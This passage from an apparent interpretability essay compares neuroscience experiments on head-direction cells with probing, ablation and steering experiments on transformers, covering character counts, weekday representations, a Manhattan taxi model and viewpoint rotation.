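Researchers can obtain some evidence about the character count that is hard to obtain about heading in rats. Anyone can work out the correct count from the text, whereas a rat's heading has to be measured with a tracker. Researchers have also identified the attention heads that use the count, as they have identified the cells in flies that compare heading with a goal, and they can change the model's representation of the count without changing the text.

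Unlike heading, the count rises from the start of a line to the end without wrapping around, so position 150 is not next to position 1. The helix in Llama circles in two dimensions as the count rises, while the third dimension increases almost steadily and keeps the ends apart. The count also has a natural zero at the line break, whereas the reference direction of head-direction cells is arbitrary.

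The larger difference is that a ring attractor carries its heading, including any errors, from one moment to the next, whereas the transformer estimates the count afresh at each token from the earlier tokens. An artificial change to the count at one token therefore need not affect the count at the next, although heads in the second layer do use some of the first layer's estimates. But a misleading marker stays in the text, so the heads can attend to it again at later tokens.

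## Which of these experiments can be run on a transformer

Most of the experiments on head-direction cells have a counterpart in a transformer. Several are easier to run there, because an experimenter can repeat a trial exactly and change one thing at a time. The counterparts test the claim that part of an activation represents a value, such as the day of the week or the number of characters so far in a line. The table lists each counterpart with a result that would count against the claim.

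| Experiment on animals | Counterpart in a transformer | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves | Change the wording and topic but keep the value | The decoded value changes with the wording |
| Moved landmarks | Make two sources of the value disagree | The state always matches one word, whatever the rest of the text says |
| Vestibular lesions | Ablate the heads that supply the value | Tasks that need the value suffer no more than others |
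| Recordings of many cells | Compare the spacing of the values across contexts | The spacing changes although the text gives no reason for it |
| Homing errors | Compare wrong answers with the value inside the model | They match no more often than by chance |
| Moving the bump | Overwrite the value early in the network | The output does not change to fit |

### The same value in different words

Taube and colleagues could separate head direction from location because their rats faced north in many places. The equivalent test in a transformer is to keep the day at Monday, vary everything else in the text, and check that a probe still decodes Monday. Gupta and colleagues came close by putting each day's name into thousands of passages from the web, but they took the activation at the name itself, so the day and the word always changed together.

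An experimenter could check whether a probe detects the day itself or only the word for it by training the probe on prompts that name the day and testing it on prompts that only imply it, for example with a date. If the probe failed on the second set, it probably learned to detect the word. The character count already passes a version of this test, since no token states the count and very different lines can have the same one.

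Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, tried something similar with heading. Their prompts describe a viewer turning on the spot, left or right, in multiples of 90 degrees, and name the object in view after each turn except the last. The model has to name the object in view after the last turn, or answer "unknown" if the viewer has not faced that way before. Probes recovered the direction and size of each turn with over 99 percent accuracy in most layers, unsurprisingly, since the text states them. The resulting orientation was harder to decode because the text does not state it. In one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe's accuracy rose over the first 20 layers and then fell.

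Probing for orientation is a fair test of tuning because many sequences of turns lead to the same orientation. But after a single turn, that turn alone determines the orientation, so a probe can beat chance by reading only the latest turn. Comparing prompts that end with the same turn but in different orientations would control for this.

### Two sources that disagree

A prompt can make a day's name conflict with a date, much as experimenters made a white card conflict with a rat's own sense of direction. For example, "It was Thursday, 3 March 2025" contradicts itself because that date was a Monday. The experimenter would decode the day from the model's state at a later word and check whether it matches the name or the date. They would also need to confirm with separate prompts that the model knows which day the date fell on, and to vary the order of the name and date in case the model favours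 whichever comes later. If the state still matched "Thursday" after the text had called that word a misprint, it would represent which word appeared rather than the day in question. Researchers do not seem to have run this test yet.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, shuffled the seven days around a new ring and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of pairs that were neighbours on it. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar ring that Engels and colleagues had described, while the third and fourth showed the new ring. The model's predictions at first followed the calendar, soon stopped doing so, and with more examples came to follow the new order.

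When experimenters moved a light, the preferred directions of rats' head-direction cells often turned part of the way with it. In Llama, the old ring stayed in place and a second one formed alongside it. This is somewhat like what happens in two connected rooms, where some directional cells reverse between the rooms and others do not. An experimenter who looked only at the largest components in Llama would have predicted the wrong answers.

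Researchers disagree about whether the model uses the new layout to make its predictions. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model can do the task by copying alone. Induction circuits are groups of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Arditi tested the idea on a grid of 16 unrelated words, where the model has to predict a neighbour of the current word. Ablating the 32 heads most strongly involved in copying lowered accuracy from about 90 to about 40 percent, whereas ablating 32 random heads lowered it only to about 85 percent. The grid layout survived ablation of the copying heads but broke up when Arditi ablated the heads that bring in information from the preceding word.

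Those heads could produce the layout as a by-product. The preceding word is always a neighbour, so each word's vector picks up a little of its neighbours' vectors. The same reasoning works for seven days on a ring. Start with seven perpendicular vectors of length 1, which have no order at all, and add to each the average of its two neighbours:

e_i′ = e_i + (e_(i−1) + e_(i+1)) / 2.

The inner product of two of the new vectors is 1 for neighbouring days, 0.25 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. A plot of the two largest principal components now shows a ring, although nothing has yet used the order of the days.

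Park and colleagues ran a preliminary causal test on rings of unrelated words. They changed a word's first two principal components to match those of another word on the ring. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the second word in 61 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent without the change and 17 percent with a random vector. So the components affect the output. But changing them may simply make the model treat one word as another, which would work just as well if the words were not arranged in a ring.

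In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) think that copying and a representation of the whole layout operate together. In one prompt, they mixed sequences from a grid and a ring built from the same 16 words. The two layouts appeared in perpendicular sets of principal components, which they consider hard to explain by copying. But principal components are perpendicular by construction, so their steering experiment is better evidence. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to the activations on a ring prompt moved the model's preferences 45 percent of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length and a vector computed after shuffling the "grid" and "ring" labels both had almost no effect.

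Even if the layout has some effect, models may be unable to use it for other tasks. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) put the sequence of words in the user's message and asked four open-weight models to give the next word in their reply. The layout formed as well as before, but the models predicted valid neighbours much less reliably than when they continued the sequence directly. The models also did poorly at learning rules such as "give the word two places further down the grid" from examples. Several did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the whole difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert", and these representations would not meet Yetman's demand for use in more than one task.

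### Removing the supply

A toxin in the inner ear deprives a rat of information about turning while leaving its brain intact. The closest equivalent in a transformer is to ablate the attention heads that bring in the value from earlier tokens. A probe should then confirm that the value is gone, and the model should still do well on tasks that don't require it. Setting a head's output to zero can create activations that don't normally occur, so replacing it with the head's average output over many prompts is safer.

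Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a model that other researchers had trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan. It receives a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW", and predicts the next move. Beckmann and colleagues could decode from its activations which of about 4,500 intersections the taxi had reached. They then removed the information about position stored at earlier tokens. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, decoding accuracy fell from 99.8 percent to 14.8 percent. Accuracy stayed at 99.8 percent when they removed an equally large random part of the activations, and was 99.0 percent when they removed the stored information about past moves. The model evidently updates its earlier estimates of position instead of adding up every move afresh, which makes it resemble a rat doing path integration.

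The taxi model also has a circular representation of direction, which Beckmann and colleagues call a "goal compass". It gives the bearing of the destination from the taxi, with a typical error of 18 degrees. The taxi's moves are already compass directions, so the model doesn't need to track which way the taxi is facing, and the goal compass is more like a fly's goal signal than like head-direction cells. On trips that started 18 to 32 moves from the destination, removing the compass reduced the share of rides that reached it from 94 percent to 23 percent, but more than 99 percent of moves were still legal. Removing a random plane made no difference. This is the kind of selective loss that Harding asks for and that lesions in rats have rarely produced.

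The evidence for heading itself is less direct. Yang and colleagues reversed the last turn in a prompt and copied the resulting output of one attention head at a time into the original run. Only a few heads, mostly in layers 21 to 28, changed the answer much. Ablating them lowered accuracy sharply, while ablating random heads did not. But these heads act after the orientation has formed, choosing among the objects mentioned in the prompt, so ablating them is more like damaging a fly's steering neurons than a rat's inner ear.

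A closer counterpart would be to ablate the earlier heads that combine the turns, then check that the model can still output what the viewer saw first, a task that doesn't require tracking direction. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes a related experiment on a transformer that navigates a grid. The researchers erased the activations at all past direction words except the last, one layer at a time, to find the layer from which the model no longer needed them.

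### Fixed relations, and an untrained network

The preferred directions of head-direction cells keep their spacing when they drift, and a transformer's representations of the weekdays largely keep theirs from one passage to the next. This was informative in rats because the spacing persisted in sleep and in the dark. It could be less informative in a transformer, because each day's name starts from a fixed vector in the network's first layer and some of the spacing may carry over from there. Measuring the spacing at words that imply a day without naming it would avoid this problem.

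Another useful control is a network with random weights. In the trained taxi model, a linear probe on the average activation for each intersection recovered latitude and longitude almost perfectly (R² = 0.988 for both). In an untrained network of the same design, the values were 0.53 and 0.47. The probe could therefore explain about half of the variance in position before training, presumably because rides to nearby intersections have similar inputs.

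Spacing that changes between contexts counts against the claim only if the relations between the values stay the same. For example, if a prompt says the days form a line, a model that stops arranging them in a circle may be representing them correctly.

### Do wrong answers follow the internal value?

Valerio and Taube found that rats missed home by roughly the angle through which their head-direction cells had drifted. A similar test in a language model needs a value that the model computes and then uses for something else. A prompt could list a shop's closing time for each day, all seven different, and continue: "Ana arrived on Monday and went to the shop two days later. It closed at". A probe decodes the day at the word "later", and the closing time the model gives shows which day it used.

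Suppose the decoded day and the day implied by the answer are both wrong in 200 trials. If the two are unrelated and all six wrong days are equally likely, they will agree in a sixth of those trials, or about 33. Chance would rarely produce more than 44 agreements, so 60 would look like strong evidence that the answers follow the decoded day.

But a miscount usually lands on a neighbouring day. Let p_k be the share of wrong answers that are off by k days, and q_k the share of wrong decoded days that are off by k. The number of agreements to expect by chance is

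200 × Σ p_k q_k.

Suppose both are one day early in 40 percent of these trials, one day late in another 40 percent, and spread evenly over the other four days in the rest. The sum is then 0.4² + 0.4² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.33, and chance alone produces 66 agreements, slightly more than the 60 that looked convincing. In practice, an experimenter can estimate the baseline by shuffling the decoded days among trials with the same starting day and interval, then counting the agreements again.

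The 200 trials also leave out every wrong answer the model gave when the decoded day was right. If there were 800 such answers, even perfect agreement in the 200 trials would explain only a fifth of the model's mistakes.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which seven chat models counted the items in lists of 3 to 15. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true count 85 to 96 percent of the time, against about 7 percent for a probe trained on shuffled counts. The errors also clustered, with some models tending to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones. For each model, the probe was right and the answer wrong about as often as would be expected if the probe's accuracy and the model's were unrelated. The models may have had the right count and failed to report it, or the probe may have found a count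 that plays no part in the answer. In either case, the models' answers did not follow the decoded count, whereas the rats' homing errors did follow the decoded heading.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) shows why the match is evidence only if the experimenter decodes the value before the model has formed its answer.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* shows that both the correct sum and the model's own output can be decoded from its activations, even when the two differ. A probe applied late in the network may therefore pick up the answer the model is about to give, in which case its agreement with that answer would be trivial.

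A probe can also read a value because the model already has the answer. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reports tests on word problems whose answer is a + b − c, where a model might work out a + b without writing it. A probe could detect a + b once the answer had started, but not before. The model might have used the sum to get the answer, or the sum might have been recoverable by adding c back to the answer, and no probe can distinguish these. The paper therefore also reports the effect of overwriting the component for a + b before the answer formed. This changed the digit the model wrote in about 4 percent of cases, less often than overwriting a − b, which the problem does not call for. Overwriting the answer itself changed the digit in 91 percent of cases.

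The turning task suits an error test well, because each direction the viewer has faced is paired with a particular object. If a probe decodes east when the viewer faces north, and the model names the object to the east, the mistake is like a rat's homing error. Yang and colleagues attribute the models' mistakes to failing to connect the orientation with the right object. But their orientation probes were not very accurate, so the models may have had the wrong orientation in some trials. They do not report whether the wrong answers matched the decoded orientation.

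The taxi model is the closest match so far. Beckmann and colleagues took 400 states in which the model had located the taxi correctly and strengthened the signal for a wrong intersection. At the highest strength, the model's preferred move became illegal at the true intersection in 48 percent of cases, and all of those moves were legal at the wrong intersection. In about a quarter of the illegal moves the model made without intervention, a similar intersection had displaced the true one in its activations. Removing the signal for the wrong intersection in those cases more than halved the probability of an illegal move.

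### Overwriting the value

Steering a transformer corresponds to pushing the bump of activity in a fly if the experimenter steers before the model has formed its answer. A very large change can move the activation far from any value that occurs naturally, so it is best to use values from real prompts and to compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size.

At layer 11 of 48 in the taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues replaced the signal for the current intersection with that of another near the destination. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the model then chose the move that led from the new position to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 percent of trials with randomly chosen intersections.

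They also set the goal compass to 16 different bearings and let the taxi make up to 12 moves. The typical route was within 18 degrees of the chosen bearing. To do this, they added a vector as long as the rest of the activation, which is a very strong push. In a smaller set of trials, a push a quarter as strong worked nearly as well, with an average alignment of 0.83 compared with 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Doubling the strength instead cut the alignment to about 0.5, so a failed intervention may only mean that the push was too strong.

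The fly experiments suggest a further test for the character count. The number of characters left in a line is

width − count.

Raising the count by 5 should make the model predict the line break earlier, and raising the width by 5 should make it predict the break later. Raising both by 5 should leave the prediction unchanged, just as an arbitrary offset shared by the fly's heading and goal signals cancels out. Researchers have changed the count in one model and the target length in another. Changing both together would help rule out the possibility that any disturbance of these activations disrupts the prediction. If changing both made the model mispredict the break, it would be hard to argue that the two states represent a count and a width that the model compares.

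### What has no close counterpart

An experimenter can measure a rat's heading independently of its brain activity. With a language model, the experimenter has to work out the correct value from the same text that the model receives. That text is enough to determine the character count, but it can leave the correct weekday unclear. If a prompt gives the wrong weekday for a date and the model's output follows the prompt, the experimenter has to decide whether the model's internal state should match the prompt or the calendar.

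A transformer has no sense organ that one could destroy while leaving the network intact. The closest equivalent is deleting or garbling the words that describe a turn. A rat's inner ear slightly misjudges every turn, but a transformer receives its tokens exactly as written, so its errors must arise in its processing. Those errors can still build up, as in the taxi model, where the noise in the position signal grew with the number of moves.

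Head-direction cells stay active without any landmarks, and even in sleep. A transformer computes nothing until it receives a token, so it has no equivalent of the sleep recordings. Darkness has a partial equivalent, because the network stores results from earlier tokens and can use them later. An experimenter could add sentences that give no information about the day or the viewer's orientation and check whether the decoded value stays the same. Stored estimates mattered a great deal in the taxi model, and they also helped it recover after it had briefly mislocated the taxi.

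The remaining difference concerns function. A drifted head-direction signal plausibly counts as wrong because evolution preserved the cells for keeping track of heading, but nothing in a transformer evolved. One reply is that training can play the same role as natural selection. It adjusts a network's weights according to whether they improve its predictions, so a mechanism may persist because it tracks the length of a line and thereby predicts line breaks. A count misled by a stray marker is then wrong for much the same reason as a drifted signal. Shea's account supports this reply because it treats learning, as well as natural selection, as a source of functions.

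The reply works only for features that training kept because of what they track. Word statistics alone can produce a circular arrangement of the weekdays. If Arditi is right, a layout learned from a prompt is a side effect of copying, so it has no function, just as making a sound is not a function of the heart.

Comparing models with different training can help tell these cases apart. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode 99.6 percent of intersections in the taxi model trained on random rides, but only 17.1 percent in a model of the same size trained on nearly shortest routes. What the model had to predict evidently affected whether it learned to keep track of its position. For the character count, one could train two identical models on the same text but exclude line breaks from the predictions used to train one of them. If the count formed equally well in both, predicting line breaks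 could not be what gave it its function.
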